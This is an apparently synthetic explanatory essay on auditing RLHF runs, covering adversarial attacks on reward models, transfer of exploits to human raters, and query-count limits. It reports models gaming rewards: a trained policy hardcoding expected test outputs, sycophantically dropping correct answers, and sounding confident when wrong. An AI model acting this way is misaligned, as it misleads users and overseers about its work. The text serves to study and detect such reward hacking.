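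How well the data can show a preference for a feature depends on how common the feature is. If it appears in 10 percent of answers, about 18,000 of the 100,000 pairs will contain one answer with it and one without. Chance alone would move the share of wins among those pairs by only about 0.4 percentage points, so even a preference of 51 to 49 would probably show. If the feature appears in one answer in 10,000, only about 20 pairs will differ in this way. A strong preference that produced 19 wins out of 20 would still be noticeable, but a moderate one that produced 12 would not, because a fair coin lands heads at least 12 times in 20 flips about a quarter of the time.

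An auditor can run the same count on the preference data to see whether answers with a given feature tend to win, though those answers may win because they are also better in other ways.

### What a choice between two answers leaves out

A classifier applies the same threshold to every image, so an attacker can probe that threshold repeatedly. A rater's comparison, however, shows only which of two answers the rater preferred. If both answers are wrong, the rater may have recognized both errors and picked the less harmful answer. An auditor who finds wrong answers among the preferred ones therefore needs separate evidence that raters thought they were right.

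A developer could create something like a threshold by keeping B fixed and varying A. The search would then find where answers become better than B. That may not be where a rater would start accepting answers as correct, and it would move if the developer replaced B.

Attackers also choose their queries far more carefully than developers do in ordinary RLHF. The Boundary Attack adjusts its sideways steps so that about half of them succeed, which means each reply to such a step provides close to one bit of information. RLHF developers don't pick pairs of answers for being near the limit of what the rater can judge. In some pairs the two answers are almost identical, and in others one is plainly broken, so the rater's choice reveals little.

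Ordinary RLHF fits a reward model to the raters' choices, and the optimizer works from that model's scores. A comparison-based search would instead use the choices to steer the policy's weights directly. In the proofs by Tang and colleagues and by Ye, the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of adjustable parameters. Tang and colleagues' simulated robots had between 18 and 108 of them, and a language model has billions. Fitting a reward model avoids this problem. It also makes the raters' part closer to a survey of their preferences than to a search for their weak points, because the search takes place afterwards, against the reward model.

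## Attacking a model of the raters: which exploits carry over to people

For attackers of image classifiers, as for RLHF developers, each query to the target takes time or money, and a thorough search often needs more queries than they can make. One solution is to use their limited queries to train a copy of the target and then search the copy, which takes almost no time or money to query. An attack made this way works only if it transfers from the copy to the original.

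### Attacking a copy

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, tried this on a classifier of handwritten digits hosted by the company MetaMind. They could only send it images and see the labels it returned. They began by drawing 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, getting the classifier's labels for them, and training a small network of their own on the labelled digits.

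The researchers then used this substitute to choose the next queries. For each digit, they worked out which small changes to the pixels would most affect the substitute's output, made those changes, and had the target label the altered digit. Each round doubled the collection, which held 6,400 labeled images after six rounds. The choice of queries mattered, since substitutes trained on labels for random noise failed to learn.

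The researchers then attacked the substitute, whose internals they knew. They shifted every pixel by a fixed amount in whichever direction increased the substitute's error, and sent the altered images to MetaMind's classifier. It got 79 percent of them wrong, compared with about 5 percent of ordinary digits. When the researchers started from 150 standard test digits instead of their own drawings, it got 84 percent wrong. The same strategy, with simpler substitutes, produced error rates of 96 percent on a classifier hosted by Amazon and 89 percent on one hosted by Google.

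The substitute trained from the trackpad drawings recognized only 67 percent of ordinary digits, but Papernot and colleagues found no strong link between a substitute's accuracy and the success of its attacks. They attribute the transfer of attacks to similar decision boundaries. Two models that learn the same task from similar data tend to separate a 3 from an 8 in roughly the same places, so a change that pushes an image across one model's boundary often pushes it across the other's. Larger changes transfer better, although people can also see them more easily. On a target that the researchers trained themselves, doubling the pixel shift raised the transfer rate from 22 percent to 85 percent.

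In RLHF, the reward model is the substitute for the raters. The MetaMind result suggests that a reward model could expose the raters' weaknesses even if it predicts their choices only moderately well. But MetaMind's classifier and its substitute were both machine-learning models trained to recognize digits. A reward model and a person have much less in common, so we can't assume that the same share of attacks will transfer.

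### Errors that only the reward model makes

A reward model can give a bad answer a high score for two reasons. It may have predicted the raters' judgment incorrectly, in which case they would reject the answer if they saw it. Or its prediction may be correct, and the raters would mistakenly approve the answer too. The second is an inherited error, because the reward model learned it from people.

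Training can't distinguish the two, because both raise the reward. The difference appears only when people read the answers.

A reward model's own errors are most likely where preference data is sparse. For example, raters may never have compared an answer without any punctuation with a normal one. The reward model still scores such an answer, but nothing in the data constrains that score.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* presents Adv-RM, a method that looks for these errors automatically. It trains a policy to write answers that one reward model scores highly and a second scores very low. The policy's reward is the first model's score minus several times the second's, as long as the first model scores the answer above its average for ordinary answers to the same prompt. The method then keeps only answers on which the two models' scores differ by an unusually large amount.

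The researchers attacked three leading reward models. Four people then compared pairs of answers without knowing which method had produced each one. An attack succeeded if they preferred the answer that the reward model had ranked lower. The table also includes plain over-optimization, where the researchers trained a policy on the reward for three times the length that gave the best results.

| Reward model | Flaw that Adv-RM found | Success of Adv-RM | Success of plain over-optimization |
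|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Gemma 27B | High scores for repeating the prompt | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | High scores for nonsense in the middle of a long text | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | High scores for text without punctuation | 79% | 18% |

An attack counts as a success here only if people see through it, so these success rates are not evidence that training can fool raters. The middle figures measure how reliably Adv-RM finds flaws that don't transfer to people. The attacks hardly transferred between reward models either. There was some weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models.

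The right-hand column is closer to an ordinary training run that has gone on too long. People overruled the reward model in about a fifth of those pairs, and in the rest they agreed with it or saw no clear difference. Some of the answers they preferred were presumably better, and others may have won approval without deserving it. The experiment can't distinguish these cases because nobody checked whether the answers were correct.

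*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports an even more extreme case. The attacking model writes ordinary text, and a fixed code swaps each token for another, so the reward model receives nonsense. The attacker learned which nonsense scores well by training on the score alone. The target ranked first on a public benchmark of reward models. It gave GPT-5's answers an average of 17.5, random tokens −3.4, and the attacker's gibberish up to 43.8. With one version of the code, all 800 test outputs outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

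Random tokens score badly, so the attacker had to find particular strange patterns that get a high reward. An ordinary RLHF run would be unlikely to find these patterns. Its policy has no such code between it and the reward model, and a KL penalty, which Zhang and colleagues switched off, normally discourages it from leaving ordinary language.

Ordinary optimization can still produce very odd text if it goes far enough. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained several policies against one reward model with KL penalties of different strengths, then asked people to compare the resulting summaries of Reddit posts with the posters' own. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, people liked them less and less while the reward model predicted that they would like them more, until its predictions were negatively correlated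 with people's preferences.

One of the over-optimized policies summarized a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics. It wrote that he "stubbornly postponees" starting the hobby, added a string of question marks, and ended with profanity and "pls". It used nearly the same wording to summarize an unrelated post about an employee who watches Netflix at work. An auditor can look for such recurring phrases without raters. These phrases suggest that the policy has found something the reward model scores highly regardless of the prompt.

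Developers can remove many of these flaws. Adv-RM adds about 1,000 pairs to the preference data, each with an ordinary answer labeled better than an adversarial one, and trains a new reward model. After two rounds, the attack stopped working, and policies could train for two to three times as many steps before their quality fell.

This repair works less well on errors that reward models inherit from raters. If both reward models learned the same bias, they won't disagree about it, so Adv-RM won't find it. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested Adv-RM on sycophancy, measured by how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. One model did so 34 percent of the time before RLHF, 68 percent after ordinary RLHF, and 48 percent after RLHF with a reward model repaired by Adv-RM. The researchers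 attribute the remaining increase to biases that both reward models share.

### Errors that the reward model inherits

Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier summarization project whose raters liked summaries that copied sentences from the article. The resulting model copied heavily, and the raters thought its summaries were good, though the researchers thought they were fairly poor. The reward model had predicted the raters' judgments well, so a more accurate one would still have rewarded copying.

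To avoid a repeat, Stiennon and colleagues gave raters detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and gave them regular feedback. Raters then agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. Like the white lines that helped people judge the robot hand's depth, these changes improved the judgments rather than the algorithm.

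The preference for longer summaries mixes the two kinds of error. When raters compared two summaries of a news article, they chose the longer one 62 percent of the time, and the larger of two reward models did so 65 percent of the time. For Reddit posts, the figures were 56 and 60 percent. A longer summary can cover more of the original, so much of this preference may be reasonable.

Another of their tests gives a better idea of how much of the length preference came from people. Raters made small edits to improve summaries, and other raters compared the edited versions with the originals. The table shows how often people and the reward model preferred the edited version.

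| | People | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| All improving edits | 84.1% | 82.8% |
| Edits that also made the summary shorter | 76.4% | 62.6% |

People were about 8 percentage points less likely to prefer an improvement if it shortened the summary, and the reward model was about 20 points less likely. So part of the model's bias toward length probably came from raters, but the larger part did not. The 8 points may overstate the raters' bias, because the edits that shortened summaries could have been less obvious improvements.

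The preference for length also affected the final policy, which learned to write longer summaries. People preferred the larger policy's summaries to the human-written ones about 70 percent of the time, and about 65 percent after Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than length.

Reward models' bias toward agreeing with the user seems to come at least partly from people, since people also tend to prefer answers that match a user's beliefs. But Shapira and colleagues did not show people the answers that their reward models scored, so we can't tell how much of the models' bias people would share.

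Formatting may matter less for correctness. In the Adv-RM paper, a policy over-optimized against a reward model trained on simulated preferences often still wrote good answers, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. A list with unnecessary headings may please or annoy a reader without changing what it claims. Formatting becomes an exploit if it makes a wrong answer look more carefully researched, and an auditor would have to test for that on wrong answers.

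A confident tone is a more worrying candidate, because readers reasonably take confidence as a sign that the writer knows the answer. If the reference policy is usually right when it sounds certain, raters who favor certainty are using a good cue. Training can make this cue unreliable by teaching the policy to sound certain even when it is wrong. To check for this, the auditor needs both people and the reward model to judge pairs of answers that make the same claims in different tones. If the reward model scores the confident version higher but people don't prefer it, the error is specific to the reward model.

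### An adversary trained on a model of people

Some attacks on neural networks carry over to human perception. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* tested people on images altered using machine-learning models. The alterations changed how people classified the images, but affected machines far more.

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) reports the most direct test of a surrogate attack on human choices. The team fitted a small neural network to people's choices in simple games, froze it, trained an adversary against it by reinforcement learning, and then let the adversary play against new people. Training the adversary directly on people would have taken too many rounds and too much waiting, which is also why RLHF developers use a reward model.

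In the first game, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face if their choice had earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary set which squares would carry a reward, aiming to make people choose one particular square, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, so it couldn't simply give the target more. It learned to assign many of the target's rewards early on, and to assign the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to choose it. The 157 participants chose the target 70 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent that equal rewards might suggest.

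The adversary had reached 76.4 percent against the fitted network, so about three quarters of its advantage over an even split carried over to people. The attack needed a good model of people. Against simulated human players, an adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm instead of the fitted network reached only 58 percent.

The second game tested attention. On each of 350 trials, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and do nothing when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare shapes. People made 9.5 errors on average when the timing was random and 11.7 when the adversary chose it, an increase of 23 percent.

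In the third game, people played ten rounds as investors. Each round they received 20 units and could send some to a trustee, played by the adversary. The experimenters tripled whatever the investor sent, and the trustee decided how much to return. One adversary, trained to earn as much as possible, repaid generously at first to build trust, then cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. Another adversary, trained to equalize the two players' earnings, produced a smaller gap than either the first adversary or the random trustee. Both adversaries did slightly worse with people than in simulation.

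These results show that a search against a frozen model of people can find strategies that work on new people. However, this was easier in the games than it would be in RLHF, partly because the participants chose between squares or amounts of money and did not have to judge whether a claim was true. In the first and third games, the adversary also adapted to each player's choices, while a policy in ordinary RLHF writes its answer without seeing the rater's earlier responses. The attention game is closer to RLHF here, since its adversary received no information about the player, and that adversary had a modest effect.

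Dezfouli and colleagues also point out that an adversary can push the fitted network into situations its data never covered, where it no longer predicts people well. Some of the adversary's exploits will then work on the network but not on people. The gibberish attack on reward models is an extreme case of this problem.

### How an exploit can spread to other tasks

A policy can also carry an exploit from one task to another. Beigi and colleagues trained a policy, the Hacker, to find answers that a frozen reward model overrates. A second network, the Auditor, tried to detect these answers from the reward model's internal activations, and the Hacker received more reward when the Auditor missed them.

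In one experiment, researchers trained the Hacker only on programming tasks where it could cheat, for example by writing the expected test outputs directly into the program. Afterward, it abandoned correct answers 58.7 percent of the time when a user disagreed, up from 36.2 percent, although nothing in the training had rewarded agreement. Conversely, a Hacker trained on sycophancy cheated on 28.3 percent of programming tasks, up from 4.2 percent.

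No people rated these answers, so the experiment doesn't show that either exploit would win human approval. The Hacker was also under more pressure to exploit the reward than an ordinary policy is. Even so, an auditor who finds cheating on one kind of task should also test other kinds, including tasks that the raters never saw.

The Auditor did well at recognizing exploits that the reward model scored highly. Good answers and exploits both averaged about 0.9 on the reward model's scale, but the Auditor gave good answers an average probability of 0.89 of being genuine and exploits 0.21. Beigi and colleagues caution that it may miss failures caused by faults in the preference data. If raters consistently preferred a flaw, the Auditor would rate an answer with that flaw as genuine, so anyone who suspects such errors still has to ask people.

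### Sorting high-reward answers

The auditor of the example run can use the 1,000 test questions to separate the two kinds of error. For each question, the auditor draws sixteen answers from the trained policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The auditor has to select within each question because raters compared answers to the same prompt, so the reward model was never trained to compare answers to different questions.

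New raters then judge the 1,000 answers, with the same time limits and instructions as the raters in training. More careful raters would reject answers that the original raters would have approved, so an exploit that works on people would look like a fault in the reward model alone. The new raters should come from a similar group, but exclude anyone whose choices trained the reward model, and they shouldn't see the scores. The auditor asks them whether they would accept each answer as correct, because comparing two answers wouldn't reveal that. With three raters per answer and a majority vote, the test needs 3,000 judgments, or 3 percent of the number used in training.

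Replacing human judges with another language model is risky. When Adv-RM attacked the Llama-Nemotron reward model, human judges confirmed 83 percent of the attacks, but Llama 405B confirmed only 24 percent.

Separately, the auditor compares each answer with the known correct one. Suppose that the results are as follows.

| | New raters approve | New raters reject |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 640 | 50 |
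| Wrong | 190 | 120 |

The 640 correct answers that raters approved deserved their high scores. Raters rejected another 50 correct answers, which also shows a weakness in the raters, perhaps a dislike of answers that contradict the user. If the original raters shared that dislike, the reward model hasn't fully copied it, since it ranked these answers first.

The 120 answers that are wrong and rejected include the reward model's own errors. Some may be the best of sixteen bad answers, so the auditor should check whether the same sixteen included one that raters would have approved. If so, the reward model ranked the answers incorrectly, and more comparisons of this kind should help correct it. If the reward model learned an error from raters, more comparisons from raters with the same weakness wouldn't correct it and could strengthen it.

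The 190 wrong answers that raters approved may exploit people. To find out why raters approved them, the auditor changes one feature at a time. For example, the auditor can rewrite all 190 in a more hedged tone without altering their claims. Another group then judges both the original and hedged versions, with no rater seeing both versions of the same answer. If this group approves 150 of the originals and 100 of the hedged versions, the confident tone accounts for about 50 approvals. The new group has to judge the originals too because some of the first approvals were due to chance, and the auditor would otherwise attribute all 90 lost approvals to the change of tone.

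The auditor also scores both versions with the reward model. If the hedged versions score lower, the reward model has learned the same weakness as the raters, and training rewarded the policy for sounding more confident. Choosing the best of sixteen answers is itself a form of selection, so the 190 approved wrong answers don't show how often users will see such answers. They also don't show that training caused them. To check that, the auditor has to repeat the procedure with the reference policy. If it also yields about 190 approved wrong answers, the weakness was probably there before training.

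## Counting the judgments a training run draws from its raters

In the example run, raters made 100,000 comparisons and the reward model produced 2 million scores, so only the comparisons count as human judgments. An auditor should record the number of scores separately because it shows how thoroughly the optimizer searched the surrogate.

### What counts as a query

Several people may judge the same pair of answers, which makes its label more reliable, but the extra judgments give no information about answers that nobody has compared yet. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on measuring how strongly people prefer an answer, uses a dataset in which two experts and two crowdworkers judged each pair. The researchers trained on one randomly chosen judgment per pair to imitate ordinary RLHF.

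Repeated judgments are easy to miss because a dataset may store only the result of a vote. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists the sources of the labels in preference benchmarks. Some labels record one person's choice, others record a majority vote, and those in a benchmark of social media replies are based on upvote counts.

When raters rank answers, counting pairs can overstate how much the raters revealed. The raters for OpenAI's InstructGPT models ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 overlapping pairs but, without ties, carries at most 18.5 bits, about half of what 36 separate choices could carry. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the reward model overfit after one pass when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, so they then treated the pairs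 from each prompt as a single training example.

Training on the same labels again doesn't add queries either. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained reward models on labels from a larger reward model. Four passes over a dataset worked no better than one, but a single pass over four times as much data worked much better.

Some preference pairs involve no rater. *RightDiff* (2026), a paper on training reward models, draws partly on a public dataset of computer programs. The dataset's creators put bugs into working programs and labeled the corrected versions as better. They also removed comments that would have revealed the bugs. These labels reflect correctness, so they can't pass on a rater's weakness.

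Other labels record more than a choice. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat models, annotators also rated how much better their preferred answer was on a four-step scale, which allows eight possible replies, or up to three bits. A written explanation can reveal even more, because it may include the rater's reasons. *EnGRICH* (2026) trains reward models on 60,000 pairs, 12,000 of which have critiques derived from human feedback. An auditor therefore needs to know what the raters supplied as well as how often.

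### Counts from published runs

The number of human judgments has varied enormously, even among well-known runs.

| Run | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, one simulated robot task | 700 | Comparisons of short clips |
| Christiano and colleagues, one Atari game | 5,500 | Comparisons of short clips |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 33,207 | Rankings of four to nine answers |
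| *Llama 2*, 2023 | 1,418,091 | Comparisons that Meta collected |
| *EnGRICH*, 2026 | 60,000 | Preference pairs, some with critiques |
| *RightDiff*, 2026 | About 109,000 | Pairs from public datasets, including the programs with bugs |
| Example run | 100,000 | Comparisons of two answers |

InstructGPT's rankings contain between about 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs, before the researchers dropped ties. Meta combined its own comparisons with public datasets to get about 2.9 million comparisons. Over a million of those came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and about 33,000 were synthetic. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, each on its own mixture of the data, so the total is larger than the number of comparisons used to train either model.

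Reported totals also depend on which part of a dataset someone counts. *Llama 2* lists 166,353 comparisons in Anthropic's public data on helpfulness and harmlessness, while *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) counts 160,800 in its training portion. *RightDiff* assembled about 109,000 pairs but selected 55,000 of them for its two training stages.

The two 2026 projects in the table both use HelpSteer3, a public dataset of human preferences, so adding their counts could include the same judgments twice. An auditor should still count reused labels toward each run that trains on them, because each optimizer can learn from them even if the raters answered only once.

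The newest row for a developer's own chat model is Llama 2, from 2023. The 2026 rows come from research projects that reused existing data, so they are a poor guide to the number of judgments used to train a current commercial model. An auditor needs the developer's annotation records to count those judgments.

A reward model gives many more scores than its raters make comparisons. In the Atari experiments, training lasted 50 million time steps, about 9,000 for each human comparison. Human time was already a major expense. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for a day of computing.

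InstructGPT's reward model scored 256,000 answers during reinforcement learning. Llama 2's scored about 100,000 to 200,000, based on 200 to 400 rounds of PPO with 512 answers each. This excludes answers scored to select the best of several samples, and is far fewer than the human comparisons Meta collected. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used 2 million answers per run in one experiment, the same number as the example run. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) used 300,000 for PPO on a summarization task. An auditor therefore can't infer the number of reward-model scores from the number of human comparisons, or the reverse.

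### How many queries an attack needs

Whether 100,000 judgments are enough to exploit raters depends on how hard their weaknesses are to find. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) defines a measure of this difficulty for image classifiers and similar systems.

Their measure starts from an attacker who knows everything about the classifier and may change each input by a limited amount. Suppose this attacker can make the classifier wrong on 40 percent of inputs. The query complexity is the smallest number of queries that lets a second attacker make it wrong on at least half as many, 20 percent, with a probability of 0.99. The second attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task and the learning algorithm, but not the classifier's training data. The measure therefore reflects only what the second attacker has to learn from queries.

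Głuch and Urbanke based the definition on substitute attacks like the one by Papernot and colleagues. In these attacks, the attacker first asks all the questions and then has to choose changes for every input without asking any more. A training run works the same way if the raters finish judging before the optimization starts.

A counting argument gives a minimum number of questions an attacker must ask. An attacker who asks q yes-or-no questions can receive at most 2^q different sets of replies, and so can end up with at most 2^q different attacks. Suppose each attack works on only one in a million of the classifiers that training could have produced. To succeed with probability 0.99, the attacker needs at least 990,000 possible attacks, which takes at least 20 questions.

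An attacker can need many more queries when it has to explore each part of a classifier separately. A nearest-neighbor classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example, so its behavior in one region reveals little about another. For a simple two-dimensional task, Głuch and Urbanke prove that the number of queries needed to reach a fixed share of the maximum error is proportional to the number of training examples.

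By the same reasoning, a training run should need more judgments to find a weakness that varies from rater to rater than to find one that most raters share, such as trust in a confident tone.

Nobody can calculate the query complexity of a group of raters, because nobody knows how often an attacker with full knowledge of them would succeed. The number of judgments alone therefore can't show that a run had enough queries to exploit its raters.

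### A limit on the gain in approval

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a simplified model of RLHF to show that, under some assumptions, the number of comparisons limits how much training can achieve.

The model contains a large collection of possible answers. Each has a reward, R, that determines which answers raters prefer. The rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes an answer relevant with probability p. The developer chooses M pairs in advance, without knowing the rewards or which answers later prompts will make relevant, and raters compare them. The policy then picks a relevant answer. The reference policy picks without regard to reward and gets μ on average. If the trained policy has a KL divergence of K nats from it, then

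gain in average reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The part with M comes from counting answers. The M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and on average at most 2pM of them are relevant to a given prompt. The labels say nothing about the other answers, whose expected reward stays at μ. The policy therefore can't do better, on average, than always picking the best relevant answer that raters compared. Let Z be the amount by which that answer's reward exceeds μ, or zero if none does. Then for any positive number t,

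e^(t·E[Z]) ≤ E[e^(tZ)] ≤ (1 + 2pM) · e^(t²σ²/2).

The left-hand step holds because the exponential function curves upward. The right-hand step replaces the largest of the relevant terms with the sum of all of them, using the fact that e^(t(R − μ)) averages e^(t²σ²/2) for a normal distribution. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[Z] ≤ ln(1 + 2pM) / t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 · ln(1 + 2pM)) / σ, where it equals σ · √(2 · ln(1 + 2pM)).

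The part with K has the same form. By a standard inequality, after a policy moves K nats from the reference policy, its average of any quantity f is at most K plus the logarithm of the reference policy's average of e^f. Setting f to t(R − μ) and dividing by t bounds the average of R − μ by K/t + tσ²/2, and the t that minimizes this bound makes it σ · √(2K).

If p is 0.001 in the example run, about 200 compared answers are relevant to a prompt on average. Since ln(201) is about 5.3, the data limit the gain to at most 3.3σ. Ten times as many comparisons would raise this limit to 3.9σ. The KL divergence of 10 nats would on its own limit the gain to 4.5σ, so the data remain the tighter limit until there are about 11 million comparisons.

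These differences are smaller than they may look. If σ is one unit of reward in the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer 3.3σ above average beats an average answer 96 percent of the time, and one 3.9σ above average beats it 98 percent of the time.

The value of p matters as much as the number of comparisons, because only their product enters the formula. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylized measure of how well preference data carry over from one prompt to another. The value of 0.001 is an assumption for the example. The table shows the limit for other values of p, with K at 10 nats.

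| Comparisons | p = 0.0001 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5σ | 2.5σ | 3.3σ |
| 100,000 | 2.5σ | 3.3σ | 3.9σ |
| 1,000,000 | 3.3σ | 3.9σ | 4.5σ |

Repeated judgments and rankings need separate treatment because the limit in the proof depends on the number of distinct answers. If four raters each judged the same 25,000 pairs, they would make 100,000 judgments, but on at most 50,000 answers. With p at 0.001, the limit would fall from 3.3σ to 2.8σ. InstructGPT's rankings contain up to 1.2 million pairs but at most about 299,000 answers, so the limit would be 3.4σ rather than the 3.9σ calculated from the number of pairs.

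The raters' preferences determine R, and the proof doesn't require the answers they prefer to be correct. The formula can therefore be read as a limit on how much approval training can gain, whether the policy earns it with better answers or with exploits. This is an inference, since Aouad and colleagues treat R as the true reward and don't separate merit from exploitation. The limit applies only to the net gain, so a policy could gain 4σ through persuasive wording and lose 1σ through worse content, and its net gain of 3σ would still be under 3.3σ.

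A run may fall far short of the limit. Aouad and colleagues prove that a suitable set of comparisons can reach a fixed fraction of it, but their proof requires p · √(2M) to be at least 4, and in the example run it is about 0.45. Their method picks √(2M) answers, here 447, and compares every pair of them. With p at 0.001, about 64 percent of prompts would have no relevant answer among the 447.

In ordinary preference data, raters often compare each answer with only one other. In the simplified model, the optimizer would then have only the result of that comparison, and the better of two random answers averages just 0.56σ above the mean. Actual reward models can do better because they learn features that many answers share.

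Shared features can also make the 3.3σ limit fail. If raters favor a confident tone in every kind of answer, comparing some answers gives information about confident answers that nobody compared. The limit assumes that rewards are independent, which rules out a general preference for confidence, agreement or length, the kind of weakness an auditor is looking for. The 4.5σ limit would still hold if each reward follows the same normal distribution, because the KL part of the proof doesn't need different answers to have independent rewards.

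### A test with 300,000 comparisons

Aouad and colleagues also tested how the gain grows with the number of comparisons. A 70-billion-parameter reward model replaced the raters. For each of 1,000 prompts from real users, a language model wrote 600 answers, which the researchers grouped into 300 pairs. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons.

Each smaller model then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The researchers varied the number of candidates and recorded the highest average score the 70-billion-parameter model gave the picks. A developer who relied on raters would need more human judgments to find that peak.

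For the smallest reward model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the gain. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0 percent, one based on √M explained 80.3 percent, and a straight line in M explained 57.1 percent. The returns from extra comparisons therefore diminished sharply, but this model's results don't distinguish √(ln M) from ln M, because ln M only doubles as M rises from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The results for reward models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters favored √(ln M) more clearly.

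The researchers also repeated the test with simulated noise that changed about a third of the labels. The √(ln M) curve then explained about 95 to 96 percent of the variation for the two smaller reward models, and ln M fit about as well. Earlier, Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. More data helped beyond that point, but they found no similarly simple formula for the effect.

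The test supports the predicted shape of the curve but not the figure of 3.3σ, because the researchers fitted the curve's height and slope to the results. None of the four prompts they examined had rewards that exactly followed a normal distribution. No person labeled the 300,000 pairs, and the researchers fixed the pairs without regard to their rewards. Aouad and colleagues leave to future work tests with human preferences and runs that choose new pairs in response to earlier judgments.

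## Fixed preference data or fresh judgments during training

In the example run, raters could have made all 100,000 comparisons before the optimization began. Or the developer could have collected them in five batches of 20,000, training the policy after each batch and asking raters about the changed policy's answers in the next. Both plans use the same number of judgments, but in the second, the raters' earlier choices shape the later questions, so the queries are adaptive, like those of the Boundary Attack.

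Developers call several procedures "online", so an auditor can't tell from the word which one a run used. Often the policy generates new answers during training, but a reward model fitted to old comparisons scores them and raters never see them. In other cases someone judges the new answers, usually in batches. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) notes that many methods called online collect data only after each model update, which makes them partly online at best. Offline training adjusts the policy on a fixed set of answer pairs and never samples new ones.

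### What fresh judgments correct and what they confirm

A reward model learns from answers that the initial model wrote, most of which deserve low rewards. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) argues that this is why the reward model's scores can diverge from human preferences at the high rewards that training aims for. Asking raters to judge the new policy's answers provides the missing data on high-reward answers.

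Suppose the developer refits the reward model after each batch of 20,000 comparisons, then continues training the last policy at η = 3. Suppose also that one reference answer in 10,000 lacks punctuation, and that the reward model scores such answers as if raters would choose them 96 percent of the time, when raters would choose them 5 percent of the time. One answer in ten has a confident tone, which raters prefer 60 percent of the time whether or not the answer is right.

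| Batch | Answers without punctuation | How often they win | Confident answers | How often they win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | Too few pairs to tell | 10% | 60% |
| 2 | 58% | 5% | 27% | 60% |
| 3 | 0.02% | Too few pairs to tell | 56% | 60% |

Nearly half of the pairs in the second batch now contain one answer with punctuation and one without, which exposes an error in the reward model that raters don't share. Refitting the model corrects the error, and the next round of training removes the behavior. Refitting doesn't remove the preference for confidence, because the reward model had predicted it accurately and raters confirm it in every batch, so the confident tone continues to become more common.

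A developer with fixed data could apply the same total pressure all at once, at η = 6. Confident answers would again reach 56 percent, but nearly every answer would also lack punctuation, and anyone who looked at the output would stop the run. Private errors like this often spoil a policy before it has moved very far toward what raters wrongly like. Fresh judgments remove these errors, so training can continue longer in the direction raters favor, including where raters are mistaken. The simulated robot hand's illusion survived fresh judgments in this way.

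### Why questions that depend on earlier answers find more

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) studies a similar problem, in which an analyst uses random samples to estimate m averages. If the analyst chooses all m averages before seeing any data, the number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of m.

A standard inequality shows why. The chance that one average of n yes-or-no values misses the true share by more than τ is at most 2e^(−2nτ²), so the chance that any of m averages does is at most m times that. Keeping this below 1 percent requires

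n ≥ ln(200m) / (2τ²).

For a tolerance of 5 percentage points, a thousand questions need about 2,400 samples and a million questions need about 3,800.

This reasoning fails when one question depends on the replies to others. Suppose an analyst labels 1,000 answers good or bad by coin toss, then asks how often each of 1,000 irrelevant features, such as whether the third word has an even number of letters, matches the labels. The replies are all close to 50 percent. The analyst then reverses every feature that matched less than half the time and predicts each label by a majority vote of all 1,000 features. The vote matches about 79 percent of the labels, but it would match only about half of any new coin tosses. If the analyst had fixed all 1,001 questions beforehand, there would have been a 99 percent chance that every reply was within 8 points of the truth. The last reply was off by 29 points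 because the analyst used the earlier replies to construct the vote.

Dwork and colleagues point out that a single round of adaptivity is enough for this. They also describe Kaggle's data analysis competitions, where entrants submit a model, see its score on a hidden test set, and submit again. When the organizers finally score the entries on unused data, many turn out to have overfitted the old test set. The auditor's 1,000 questions would become unreliable in the same way if the developer used the results to choose between versions of the policy.

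The textbook remedy is to collect fresh samples whenever a question depends on earlier data. This takes a lot of data, since dividing a dataset among m successive procedures leaves each with only 1/m of it. Dwork and colleagues show that adding noise to the answers can greatly reduce the amount needed. One of their methods needs a number of samples proportional to the number of adaptive rounds times the logarithm of the number of questions.

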